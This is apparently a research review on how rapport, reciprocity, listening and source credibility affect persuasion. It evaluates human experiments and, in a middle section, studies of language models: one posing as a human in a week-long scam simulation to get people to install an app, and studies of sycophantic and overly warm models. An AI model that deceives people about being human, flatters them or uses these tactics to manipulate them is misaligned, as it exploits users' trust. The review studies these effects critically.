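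People also confide more in those they already like, which makes everyday observations misleading. If two colleagues confide in each other and get on well, much of the confiding may have come after the liking. Collins and Miller's estimates are for liking, so a fundraiser cannot use them to predict how many more people will donate.

Mimicry is part of the coordination component of rapport. Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh showed in 1999 that people copy each other's gestures without noticing, and that they like someone more when that person subtly copies theirs. Rick van Baaren and colleagues later found that waiters who repeated customers' words while taking an order got larger tips. Customers may partly have been rewarding the waiter for getting the order right. That explanation fits less well with another of their experiments, in which people were more likely to help pick up spilled objects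 after an experimenter had copied their posture.

In a text chat, an agent can't copy a person's gestures or posture, but it can copy their words. Wojciech Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues found in 2014 that copying people's words before asking for a charitable donation made them more likely to give. This worked even when the words were in a different order, as long as the meaning stayed the same.

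This is close to reflective listening, in which the listener restates the meaning of what someone has said, as the agent does when it tells Maya that night shifts sound exhausting. The speaker feels understood, which should make her warmer towards the listener and less defensive. In six experiments published in 2014, Noah Goldstein and colleagues found that people liked someone more, and felt more overlap with them, when they believed that person had successfully taken their perspective.

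How well someone listens is harder to study than how well the speaker believes they are listening. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* measured follow-up questions and verbal validation while strangers made small talk. Training people to connect with others did not reliably increase either behaviour, so the link between listening and connection is only a correlation. People may listen better to someone whose company they already enjoy.

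### Liking and the duty to return a favour

A compliment or patient listening can feel like a gift, and people generally believe they should repay gifts. Someone who agrees to a request after a friendly conversation might therefore do so because she feels obliged, even if she doesn't much like the person who asked.

Dennis Regan separated liking from obligation in an experiment published in 1971. Each participant rated works of art alongside a man who was working with Regan. The participant first overheard this man being either pleasant or rude on the telephone, which affected how much the participant liked him. In some sessions, the man then left during a break and came back with two Cokes, one for the participant. In others, he came back with nothing, or the experimenter provided the drinks. Later, the man asked the participant to buy raffle tickets.

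Participants who had accepted a Coke from the man selling tickets bought about twice as many as those who had not. A drink from the experimenter had no such effect, so neither good mood nor quenched thirst can explain the difference. When the man had done no favour, participants who liked him more bought more tickets. After the favour, those who disliked him bought as many as those who liked him.

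The participants knew that the man would see how many tickets they bought, so they may have bought them to avoid looking ungrateful. In *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999) designed an experiment with 166 students to separate this worry from a duty that people feel regardless of what others think of them. A later paper by Burger and colleagues reports that people return favours even when no one finds out.

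Regan's result makes nearly every experiment on rapport harder to interpret. For instance, Dolinski thinks Howard's students bought cookies to return the professor's favor of remembering their names. An experimenter who measures only compliance can't rule out this kind of explanation. Whether people comply out of obligation or liking also matters in practice, because the obligation ends once they return the favor, while a donor who likes the charity may give again.

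### Deep canvassing

The strongest field evidence on rapport and attitudes comes from deep canvassing, a kind of door-to-door campaigning in which canvassers ask voters about their own experiences, listen without judging, and share stories. The Los Angeles LGBT Center helped develop it. The first published study of the Center's work, by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, appeared in *Science*, which later retracted it.

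Broockman and Kalla then ran a new trial in Miami, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). They invited 68,378 registered voters to take a series of online surveys that appeared unrelated to the canvassing. Of the 1,825 who completed the first survey, they randomly assigned half to a conversation with a canvasser about transgender people and half to one about recycling. They compared only the 501 voters from both groups who came to the door, so that differences between people who answer the door and people who don't would not be mistaken for an effect of the conversation.

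The conversations about transgender people lasted around ten minutes. Canvassers asked voters for their views, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and asked about a time when other people had judged them for being different. Then they encouraged voters to see a parallel with what transgender people go through. On a "feeling thermometer", a scale of warmth towards a group, these voters rated transgender people about 10 points higher than the recycling group did, and the difference was still there three months later. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

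Several parts of such a conversation could persuade the voter, including the listening, the voter's own story, other people's stories and the plain information. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three more trials, with 6,869 voters, that remove some of these parts. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, a shortened version kept the arguments and the correction of misconceptions but left out the non-judgmental exchange of stories.

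| Trial and version | Voter and canvasser exchange stories | Stories in a video | Effect (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transgender people, 2016 | Yes | Yes | 0.16 |
| Immigrants, full version | Yes | No | 0.08 |
| Immigrants, shortened version | No | No | 0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Transgender people, exchange and video | Yes | Yes | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, video only | No | Yes | 0.08 |
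| Transgender people, by telephone | Yes | No | 0.04 |

These figures are averages over everyone who answered, including people who then refused to talk, so the effect on those who had the conversation is somewhat larger. Even so, 0.08 is small. In the immigration trial, it meant that people strongly supported 33% of the pro-immigrant policies on average, up from 29%. But the effect lasted at least four months, which few attempts at political persuasion achieve.

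The shortened version shows that arguments alone did not work. But it left out both the listening and the stories, and took 5 minutes on average instead of 11, so it doesn't show which difference mattered. The video-only version worked as well without voters telling a story of their own, which suggests that their stories weren't needed. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, followed this up by dropping the prompts that asked voters to draw on their own experience. Conversations in which voters only heard about the experiences of someone in the group still reduced prejudice, by no less than before.

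*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) varied listening and storytelling separately. Trained canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. The study randomly varied whether canvassers told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they practised high-quality, non-judgmental listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the change was still measurable five weeks later. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and process the conversation more, but it did not make the conversation more persuasive.

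This is the most direct evidence that someone can build rapport without changing the other person's attitude. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* likewise notes that one can respect a person without agreeing with her. Listening might still matter earlier in the process, because a voter can shut the door on a canvasser who seems to be judging her, whereas Santoro and colleagues' participants had already agreed to a video call.

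In *Listening to Understand*, Itzchakov, Weinstein and Leary study whether listening makes speakers' attitudes less polarised during disagreements. A speaker's attitude could become less extreme without her accepting anything the listener wants her to believe.

### When rapport stops helping

People are most tempted to flatter when they want something, which is also when the target has most reason to doubt the praise. In Gordon's meta-analysis, ingratiation was less effective the more transparent it was, as persuasion knowledge would predict. Once he accounted for transparency, the effect no longer differed between laboratory and field studies.

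The birthday experiments may have avoided the problem because a shared birthday looks like a coincidence rather than a tactic. Calculated praise is easier to recognize as a tactic, particularly when a request immediately follows or when the same compliment would suit anybody. The agent's sympathy at least refers to something Maya said, but she knows throughout that a charity is writing to her.

In *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction* (1971), liking increased agreement only when the request was relatively large. Sixty female students received requests from another woman, whom the experimenters had made likeable or unlikeable by varying how far she shared the participant's attitudes and how favourably she had rated the participant. Perhaps liking made no difference to small requests because people grant those to almost anyone.

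The essay request in the birthday experiment was also not trivial. But none of these studies involved a request close to a month's pay, so they can't show how large a request must be before liking stops helping. The size of a request may matter less than whether it makes the target think hard about the request itself.

Dolinski and his colleagues tested the role of involvement just after a flood had covered much of Wrocław. An interviewer asked passers-by in the city for 15 minutes to answer questions about the local press. Some heard only the request. Others first discussed with him either the colour of the new telephone booths or whether the flood clean-up was going well, and he told them that he agreed or disagreed.

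| Before the request | Agreed to the interview |
| --- | --- |
| No conversation | 20.0% |
| Telephone booths, interviewer disagrees | 36.6% |
| Telephone booths, interviewer agrees | 35.0% |
| Flood clean-up, interviewer disagrees | 23.3% |
| Flood clean-up, interviewer agrees | 43.3% |

When a subject hardly mattered to people, any conversation helped, even an argument, but when it mattered a great deal, conversation helped only if the interviewer took their side. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this pattern, because people who care about a subject pay attention to what someone says and not just to the fact that he is chatting with them. If Maya's own street had flooded, a clumsy remark about the clean-up could undo whatever the agent had gained by talking to her.

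### Which results have held up

Deep canvassing has the best record. The 2019 trials, which used preregistered analyses (fixed in advance), reproduced the lasting effect on two topics, though it was at most half the size of the 2016 effect. Broockman and Kalla did most of this work, but other teams have tested parts of it. *Analogic perspective taking and attitudes toward political organizations* found that hearing a story improved attitudes towards teachers' unions about as much as both hearing and telling one. The same intervention could also raise support for some anti-union politics. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?*, Brock-Petroshius and Gilens (2025) ran a preregistered trial on incarceration and found that canvassers could discuss racism in ways that built support for racial equity policies, though they warn that the method is not a panacea.

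Researchers have also replicated the advantage of dialogue over monologue several times. In one of Dolinski's later tests, about 1 in 17 passers-by bought incense sticks when the seller used a monologue, and 1 in 5 did when the seller first asked them whether men or women have the better sense of smell. In three more field experiments in two Polish cities, people again gave more readily after a dialogue. However, much of this evidence comes from one research group and from requests that people could grant in a minute or so.

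The similarity effect appeared with birthdays, first names and fingerprints. There is less evidence for its two limits, that the shared trait must be rare and that the requester must share it, because each rests on a single comparison in Burger and colleagues' paper. Some of the other findings are imprecise because the samples were small. In Aune and Basil's study, asking students how they felt raised the number who donated from 5 in 51 to 13 in 51, an increase of about 16 percentage points. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 1 point to 30.

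## Rapport-building by language models

Language models can make people feel rapport with them, sometimes within a single conversation. It is harder to establish whether this also makes people more likely to agree, because many experiments that vary rapport only measure how people felt about the conversation.

### What people feel

Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, asked people to discuss a career worry with a chatbot. One version had no personal history, and another made brief, generic disclosures such as "I've felt that too". In the third, participants picked one of five invented characters who had faced the same worry, and the chatbot spoke as that character.

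Among the 170 people in the final analysis, those who talked to a character reported the most rapport, especially a sense that the agent was relevant to them and of a bond with it. Generic disclosures built much less rapport. After a character made a deep disclosure, 62% of people's replies were also deeply personal, compared with 25% after its other messages.

Only this group chose whom to talk to, which may have raised their ratings. Nobody then asked them for anything, so the experiment can't show whether the extra rapport would have made them easier to persuade. But they reported a bond even though they had picked the character from a menu and presumably knew it was invented.

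*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed people for longer. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly. At the high end, it joked, simulated emotions and disclosed more about itself over time, while at the low end it was cold and formal.

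Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions about 7 points more engaging on a 100-point scale and 5 points more likeable, but no more helpful. They preferred moderate versions to intense ones. The difference in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of a conversation, a sign of attachment, instead grew over the month, and it grew faster among people with a relationship-seeking model.

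These people also reported relying on the model slightly more, by 2.7 points. The reliance measure is close to a measure of compliance because it includes acting on the model's advice, but it also includes wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions. The month of contact also shifted participants' beliefs about AI consciousness, although their assigned topics were personal matters or UK policy.

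### A week of messages before a request

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) studies scams in which criminals befriend or court someone for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. In the experiment, 22 people each texted for seven days with two partners they believed were human, one of whom was actually an AI. Both partners followed a plan for building trust through emotional support, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

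The AI persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, compared with 18% for the human. Participants also trusted the AI more, particularly in emotional trust and felt connection. It scored slightly higher on reliability too, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants sent the AI roughly 70% to 80% of their messages, and one remembered it as "a very good listener".

With 22 people, those percentages mean that about ten installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of this result depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a standard test for paired answers gives a 3% probability of a gap at least this large when there is no real difference. If none of them did, the probability is 18%.

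The human partners also recommended a different app from the AI, a puzzle app rather than a productivity app, and used a different pretext. Some participants may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners had six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues point out that they lacked the experience and desperation of people whom syndicates force to run scams. The participants came mainly from a university and had agreed to message each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas the target of a real scam can stop replying.

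A bigger problem for judging rapport is that both partners spent the week building it. Nobody asked a comparable group to install the same apps on the first day, so the study can't show how many people would have agreed without any rapport. The AI may have done better because participants felt close to it, because it wrote a better request, or because it offered a more attractive app. Participants also thought the AI was human, and someone who knows she is confiding in software might respond differently to its requests.

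### Warmth and tailoring in a single conversation

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found that a friendlier assistant could be less persuasive. In their study, 407 people in the UK read an expert panel's case for setting money aside to cover the risks of a flood barrier project in a fictional city. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

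Every version of the assistant used the same counterarguments. The versions differed in tone, which was warm or neutral, and in whether they tailored explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The table shows the average fall in confidence in the experts, so a higher number means a more persuasive assistant.

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not tailored | 11.5 | 4.0 |
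| Tailored | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The plain, neutral assistant produced the largest shift. Adding warmth alone reduced the shift by 7.5 points, and adding tailoring alone reduced it by about 7. But the effect of each feature depended on whether the other was present. When the assistant already tailored its answers, adding warmth raised the shift by 3.8 points, although a rise of that size could be chance. The assistant with both features did not differ reliably from the plain one.

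Warmth made the assistant less persuasive only when it did not tailor its answers. Averaged over tailored and untailored answers, warmth made almost no difference, so this experiment does not show that warmth generally makes a model less persuasive.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may have suited a warm tone but clashed with a neutral one. They also suggest that praise and tailoring may have signalled an intent to persuade, as persuasion knowledge would predict, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. They did not test these explanations.

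The warmth in this experiment was superficial. Each warm answer opened with one of three stock greetings that praised the question, such as "Great question", and ended with emojis. Neither was a response to what the participant had said, unlike the charity agent's sympathy about Maya's night shift. Participants rated even the neutral assistants slightly above the midpoint for warmth, so the experiment mostly tested whether stock greetings and emojis help a model that already seems friendly.

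The references to participants' backgrounds made tailored answers longer, at roughly 119 words instead of 98, which may have diluted the arguments and contributed to the loss from tailoring. Length can't explain the loss from warmth, which added no words, or the interaction, since tailoring lengthened warm and neutral answers equally. Warmth and tailoring also both made the answers easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability together, the interaction remained, but they could no longer distinguish the separate losses from warmth and tailoring from zero.

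Neither feature detectably changed what people decided. With each of the four versions of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Everyone talked to an assistant, so without a control group we can't tell how much of this switching the assistant's arguments caused. But a large effect of a friendlier manner on decisions should still have appeared as a difference between the versions.

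### Closeness and giving

A donation is closer to what the charity wants from Maya. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) had 360 people spend three minutes with an agent raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The agent had one of eight personalities: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a notional €10 to give.

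The agents' personality made no reliable difference to the amount they received. Pessimistic agents tended to receive slightly more than optimistic ones, even though participants trusted them less, thought them less competent and felt worse after talking to them. If this weak tendency is real, an agent can receive slightly more by making the conversation less pleasant.

People who felt closer to the agent gave more, by about €1 for each point on the closeness scale. This correlation doesn't show that closeness increased donations, because the experiment assigned personalities at random, not closeness. Participants rated their closeness after deciding what to give, so giving more may have made them feel closer to the agent. Generous people may also warm to fundraisers more easily.

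Rapport can also work through a third party. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) describes an experiment in which an AI persuader encouraged 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or balanced meals. In some groups, a second AI called Yuu listened alongside the participant, raised doubts, and accepted the persuader's view halfway through. Some participants had first chatted with Yuu for five turns about a habit such as exercise or sleep.

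When Yuu, a language model acting as a fellow listener, came to agree with the persuader, participants who had chatted with Yuu beforehand changed their eating intentions by 0.4 points more on a five-point scale than those who had not. They did not find the persuader any more persuasive. This is some evidence that a few minutes of small talk with a model can change what people say they want to do, though the small talk built rapport with Yuu rather than with the persuader.

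The added chat also made the session longer, and it was about the habit on which the participant had rated themselves lowest, which may have put them in the mood for self-improvement. Even with the chat, the two agents together did not reliably outperform the persuader alone. When Yuu chatted with participants but never accepted the advice, those participants changed less than people who had only the persuader.

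### Warm models that agree too much

Training a language model to be warmer can also make its answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the answers in a set of conversations to be warmer, without changing their content, and trained five models on these conversations. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to about 12 when the user expressed sadness.

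The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so the training had not generally made them less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models to be cold, using the same conversations. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate, which points to warmth as the cause. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

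An agent that gives way to the target is unlikely to change her mind. If Maya writes that she feels let down because charities waste most of their money, a model trained for warmth may be more likely to agree than to tell her about the 91p. This tendency also makes it hard to compare warm and neutral models fairly. Yazan and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every assistant the same arguments, but an agent that writes its own could become less accurate when it is made warmer.

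Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Sycophancy could still influence people by pushing them further towards what they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either after chatting with an ordinary model, after chatting with a more sycophantic one, or without a chat.

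The ordinary model was sycophantic, being 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting than those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. Most likely, the chats still contained useful information, and people allowed for some flattery when they weighed it.

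More sycophancy weakened this convergence, but participants still ended up no further apart than people who had no chat. They also found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that flattery makes critical information easier to accept and found none. Fundraisers who open with a compliment rely on a similar effect, but the model in this study was giving advice and had no goal of its own.

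Other experiments on sycophancy are mostly consistent with a small effect on attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann report that, in a study by Rathje and colleagues, standard models did not shift views on four polarised political issues, but models instructed to be sycophantic or the reverse sometimes did. Sun and Wang found that a model that agreed without flattering gained more trust, but attitudes to self-driving cars stayed largely the same. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers some evidence that AI can strengthen people's habit of seeking support for what they already think.

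The clearest exception concerns people's own quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people talked to a model instructed to treat their behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. Those told they were in the right were less willing to repair the relationship. Because the study compared approval with disapproval, some of the difference may come from criticism making people more conciliatory. Being told they have nothing to apologise for is also pleasant for people to hear, but it gives them a reason not to apologise.

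### Requests over days and single arguments

Rapport may matter for requests that follow days of contact but do little for a single argument. This would reconcile the two results, since the AI in the messaging study made its request after a week of contact, while the assistant in the flood-barrier experiment had only a few minutes to make an argument. Other differences between the studies could also explain the results. The AI in the messaging study posed as a human and offered emotional support, whereas the flood-barrier assistant used emojis and was openly an assistant.

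Time probably isn't the whole explanation. A 16-second dialogue between people was enough to raise donations, and a single five-turn chat with Yuu had some effect. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues also suggests that waiting could help or hurt. An agent should make its request early, before the novelty fades, if people comply because they enjoy talking to it, and later if they comply because they have become attached to it.

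The distinction between requests and arguments has more support, mostly from research on people. In these studies, a brief chat or shared trait made people more likely to grant small favours, whereas good listening made canvassers better liked but not more persuasive. The donation experiment with models doesn't clearly fit this pattern, since it involved a request and the agents' personality still made no reliable difference. However, all eight agents tried to build a connection by asking about a charity the participant had supported before, so they may not have differed much in rapport.

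An experiment that could settle this would vary rapport, timing and the type of appeal separately. Some participants would talk to a supportive model and others to one that was competent but not supportive. Both models would make the same request in the same words, on either the first day or the seventh. Other participants would hear an argument instead of the request, also on one of those two days. Everyone would know that they were talking to an AI. If the reconciliation is right, support would raise compliance much more on the seventh day than on the first, and would hardly affect responses to the argument.

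Such an experiment would need far more than 22 people. If 18% agree without rapport, each group needs about 200 people for the customary 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Detecting that the rise grows over a week would take more. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for studies that follow persuasion over time in real settings. Some research on companion apps already involves prolonged contact. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), for example, had 110 users of AI companions talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks, but examined the psychological impact on them rather than persuasion.

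The size of the request also matters. Installing a harmless app takes a minute, and ethical limits prevented Gressel and colleagues from staging a real financial loss. To study the requests that cost victims the most, researchers may therefore have to use the records of people who have already lost money.

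## When signs of credibility persuade

The auditor's figure helps the charity only if Maya believes that the auditor could find out where the money went and would report it honestly. In 1953, the Yale communication researchers Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley separated these two beliefs. Expertise is how far an audience thinks a source is able to make correct statements, and trustworthiness is how far it thinks the source intends to make them. An audience may think that a tobacco company's toxicologist has plenty of expertise but little trustworthiness.

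Both are judgements by the audience, so a source can have credibility that it doesn't deserve.

### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles, each with its source named at the end. All the students read the same text, but some read that an article on atomic submarines came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In an apparently unrelated survey five days earlier, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

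The main analysis covers 61 students, who read 244 articles between them. The net change below is the percentage of readings after which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the percentage after which a student moved away from it.

| Article | More credible source | Net change | Less credible source | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic submarines | Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
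| Steel shortage | Bulletin of a planning board | 22.9% | Anti-labour columnist | −3.8% |
| Antihistamines | Medical journal | 22.6% | Mass-circulation picture magazine | 13.3% |
| Future of cinemas | *Fortune* | 12.9% | Film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The source's name affected whether students accepted what they had read, but they learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% and 82% of quiz questions correctly.

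*Pravda* and the anti-labour columnist had obvious political motives, while the picture magazine and the gossip columnist mainly lacked expertise. Only the two politically motivated sources had no net persuasive effect. Bias may reduce persuasion more than a lack of expertise does, but each figure comes from about 30 readings, and the topics differed. Every article had a named source, so the study can't show whether Oppenheimer's name increased persuasion or *Pravda*'s reduced it.

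*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of evidence and found that highly credible sources generally persuade more than less credible ones, though in some conditions they persuade less. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) estimated the average advantage of credible sources at 0.42 standard deviations immediately after the message and 0.23 about two weeks later.

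### The sleeper effect

Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again after four weeks. Agreement with the credible sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the less credible ones had risen by 7.4, which left the two almost level. Hovland had seen a similar pattern during the Second World War, when an army film changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. He and his colleagues called this kind of delayed increase the sleeper effect.

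Many of the Yale students could still name the source. Even among those who had disagreed with an untrustworthy source, 55% remembered its name after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss therefore suggested that people may stop discounting an argument from a source they distrust once the source no longer comes to mind when they think about the issue, even if they can still name it.

Other researchers struggled to reproduce the effect. In 1988, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues reported 17 experiments and identified a procedure that produced it reliably. Participants noted the important arguments as they read, learned of a reason to distrust the message only afterwards, and then immediately rated the communicator's trustworthiness.

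Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets. People who had received a reason for distrust moved towards the message by 0.08 standard deviations over time, but so did people who had never seen the message. People who had heard from a credible source moved back by about 0.2 standard deviations. On average, then, the gap between the first and last groups closed mainly because the credible source's effect faded.

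Persuasion did increase over time, by about 0.25 standard deviations, when the reason for distrust came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about the message. These people have already formed a view from the arguments when they get the warning. The warning suppresses that view for a while, but its effect fades faster than that of the arguments. People who get the warning first may never take the arguments seriously, and in these studies they showed no later increase.

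The delayed increase in persuasion also depended on the kind of warning. It was 0.22 when a note stated that the message was false, but 0.02 when the source was untrustworthy. Even when the source's name came last, the increase was only 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. The popular version of the sleeper effect, in which people forget that the author was unreliable, therefore has weaker support than the version in which they lose track of a correction. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the idea to warnings on fake news, which help only briefly.

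Some newer experiments complicate the rule about order. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes five in which sensational opening words made readers suspicious at first, but belief grew later. Kumkale and Albarracín's results would predict no growth when such words come at the start of the message. A sensational opening may differ from a named source because it also draws attention to what follows.

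### When the arguments matter more

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that a source's expertise will matter most to people who have little reason to examine the arguments. In the experiment by Petty and colleagues introduced earlier, 145 students at the University of Missouri listened to a recording which proposed that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. The researchers varied three things:

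- **Involvement:** the exam might begin the following year, when it would affect the listeners, or in ten years, when it would not.
- **Source:** the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.
- **Arguments:** the strong version offered data, such as a reversal of falling test scores at universities with the exam. The weak version relied on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken the exam and now had a prestigious job.

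The table gives average attitudes to the exam in standard scores. Students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| | Expert, strong arguments | Expert, weak arguments | Non-expert, strong arguments | Non-expert, weak arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam next year | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

For students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised attitudes by about 1.1 compared with weak ones, while the expert source, the Carnegie Commission, added only 0.1. For students who would graduate before the exam began, strong arguments added about 0.3 and the expert source about 0.7. The Commission could get a favourable response from this second group even with weak arguments.

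Only two groups agreed reliably more than students who had heard nothing, and both heard strong arguments for an exam that would affect them. Among students the exam would not affect, the expert clearly persuaded more than the high-school class did, but some of that gap may exist because the class made students less likely to agree.

Strong arguments also made the speaker seem more qualified, so a good argument can itself be a sign of credibility. On an 11-point scale, students rated him 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. The source made less difference, with ratings of 6.8 for the Carnegie Commission and 5.7 for the high-school class.

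Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements. People with low involvement responded more to whether the endorsers were sports celebrities or ordinary citizens, while people with high involvement responded more to the quality of the arguments.

Careful readers can still be influenced by a source if the arguments are ambiguous. In 1994, Shelly Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran gave people a description of a new telephone answering machine, attributed to either the magazine *Consumer Reports* or sales staff at the discount store Kmart. Readers relied on the source when the task seemed unimportant, and on the arguments when the task seemed important and the arguments were clearly strong or clearly weak. But when the task seemed important and the arguments were mixed, the source affected how readers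 interpreted them, so a feature that looked like an advantage when *Consumer Reports* described it could seem like a sales pitch coming from Kmart.

The effect of credibility also depends on what people already think about the topic. Kumkale and colleagues found the largest effect, 0.75 standard deviations, among people who had no existing attitude and knew little about the issue. This fell to 0.35 by the later test. Among people who already had an attitude, the immediate effect was between 0.24 and 0.33, and how much they knew made no reliable difference. The auditor's figure should therefore persuade Maya more if she has never heard of the charity than if she already has an opinion of it, although much of the effect may soon fade.

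### Counting the arguments

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested whether the number of arguments works as a cue by giving students either three or nine arguments for comprehensive exams. Students who would not be affected by the exams agreed more when given nine arguments, whether the arguments were strong or weak. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) attributes this to a rule of thumb that favours longer messages. Students who might have to take the exams were persuaded more by nine strong arguments than by three, but less by nine weak arguments than by three. Adding weak arguments can therefore help persuade inattentive readers, but it can also make attentive readers less likely to agree.

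### The dispute over replication

Critics question what "strong" means in these experiments. Petty and colleagues chose strong arguments that had mostly prompted favourable thoughts in an earlier test, and weak ones that had mostly prompted objections, so it is not surprising that the strong ones persuaded people who thought about them. The experiments show when people think about arguments, but not what makes an argument good.

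Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, divide quality into how desirable a proposal's claimed effects are and how probable the argument makes them seem. An argument might promise graduates much higher salaries without giving a reason to expect them. If listeners respond mainly to the promise, they may think hard about a message without checking its evidence.

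Many of the successful tests also share materials. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) lists several that reused Petty and Cacioppo's messages. Johnson and Eagly argued in a 1989 meta-analysis that researchers had used "involvement" to mean different things. A student who may have to take an exam has a stake in the outcome, while someone debating abortion may be defending her values and may resist even strong arguments.

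The most direct challenge came in 2016 from Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known experiments at about 20 universities. It failed to reproduce a 1983 finding by Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. Petty and Cacioppo objected to the procedure, and Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu then obtained the effect with a revised one. When the Many Labs researchers tried the revised procedure on 1,219 people at nine sites, they found a much smaller effect and could not show that the revised procedure worked better than their own.

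This exchange was about enjoyment of thinking, so it doesn't directly test whether expertise matters more when an issue is remote. But both predictions rest on the assumption that people who think more pay more attention to argument quality. The 1981 experiment also provided only thin evidence that expertise matters more for remote issues, since the interaction between involvement and expertise only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Far more data support the general advantage of credible sources than the claim about when that advantage disappears.

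An average effect may not predict the effect in a new case, even if it has been well replicated. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021) reanalysed meta-analyses that compared two versions of a message and calculated a prediction interval for each, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall. It concluded that such design choices make little difference to persuasiveness and can't be relied on, even under the conditions that are supposed to favour them.

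This is a reason to be cautious about advice such as "cite your sources". *Argumentation Explicitness and Persuasive Effect* (1998) adds that many experiments on evidence changed citations and other features of the message at the same time.

### When credibility fails or backfires

Judson Mills and John Harvey found in 1972 that describing a communicator as an expert made him more persuasive if people learned of his expertise before the message, but not if they learned of it afterwards. Describing him as attractive helped either way. An expert's name can make people read the arguments more favourably only if they know it while reading. A reason for distrust may work even after they have finished, because it can make them reject what they have just read, as happened when Yale students reached the word *Pravda* at the end of an article.

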